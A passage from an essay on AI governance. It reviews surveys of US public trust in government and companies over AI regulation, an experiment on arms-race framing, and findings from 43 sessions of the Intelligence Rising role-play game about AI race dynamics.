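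People can prefer governments to companies without trusting governments. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In spring 2025, Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 44% of Americans said they did, while 47% said they did not. The change in wording from "government" to "country" may explain part of the difference, as may the change of president between the two surveys.

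Trust is also linked to which AI policies people support. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. In the seven-country survey, trust in technology firms had no clear connection with support for regulation. The results may differ because it is easier to agree that AI needs some regulation than to support a ban.

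These polls are about who should make the rules, not who should own the most powerful systems or command them in a war.

### Whether talk of a race changes minds

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Officials who describe AI as a race presumably expect this to win support for spending or lighter regulation, and the survey suggests they may not get it. But the question didn't mention China, and some people might have answered differently if it had.

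Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a 2018 experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by giving randomly chosen groups different messages. Some people read an argument for staying ahead of China, others a warning about an arms race, and others an appeal to common humanity. The researchers then asked some participants whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

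The argument for staying ahead made little difference, but the warning about an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by about a quarter. Americans also didn't treat cooperation and military investment as opposites. Among those who favoured cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment, and a defensive state would have much the same preferences.

This is only weak evidence that talk of a race fails to persuade. Both questions mentioned an arms race, so everyone who answered had the idea in mind. The experiment also took place more than four years before most people had used a chatbot, and a single paragraph in a survey may have less effect than years of speeches. Talk of a race might also influence a few legislators, as Kennedy hoped a national security label for Apollo would, without changing public opinion.

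### Forty-three games of AI rivalry

In the game Intelligence Rising, people act out a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments (usually the United States and China) and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides what research to do, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator decides the results. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

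*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version of the game after 30 events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reported lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

In most games, governments raced by funding companies, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority, governments competed directly, which often meant nationalising a company. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. Teams hacked one another, stole research and secretly broke agreements. American companies and leaders often argued about autonomous weapons but settled in exchange for policies or resources. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon fits this pattern better than Anthropic's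 dispute does.

Several teams often completed the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. This counts against the most extreme version of the consequence claim, though a world where two or three organisations controlled such AI would still be very unequal. Losing teams also often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, which could be dangerous for everyone.

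The designers influenced these outcomes a great deal. Three of them ran the games, interpreted the players' moves and helped write the study. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally. They also designed the game so that companies would outrun governments unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments lag behind partly reflects that rule. They tried adding teams without advanced AI research in early versions, but these teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. The standard game therefore begins with four teams already holding power. It also gives each team conditions for victory, so it can't show whether real governments would choose to race.

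The players were not typical of governments either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. About half the games took place in Britain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. A British student would probably find it harder to play China's leader. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 games, so they relied partly on memory and on reports written for clients.

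The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed to strict verification. Hasty agreements near the end often collapsed because somebody cheated. These outcomes match Fudenberg and Koh's results, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because many players and all the facilitators already knew the theory of AI races.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now think a successful agreement must guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In the earlier two-state game, such a guarantee would raise a state's payoff from holding back while its rival builds, but this would restrain only a defensive state.
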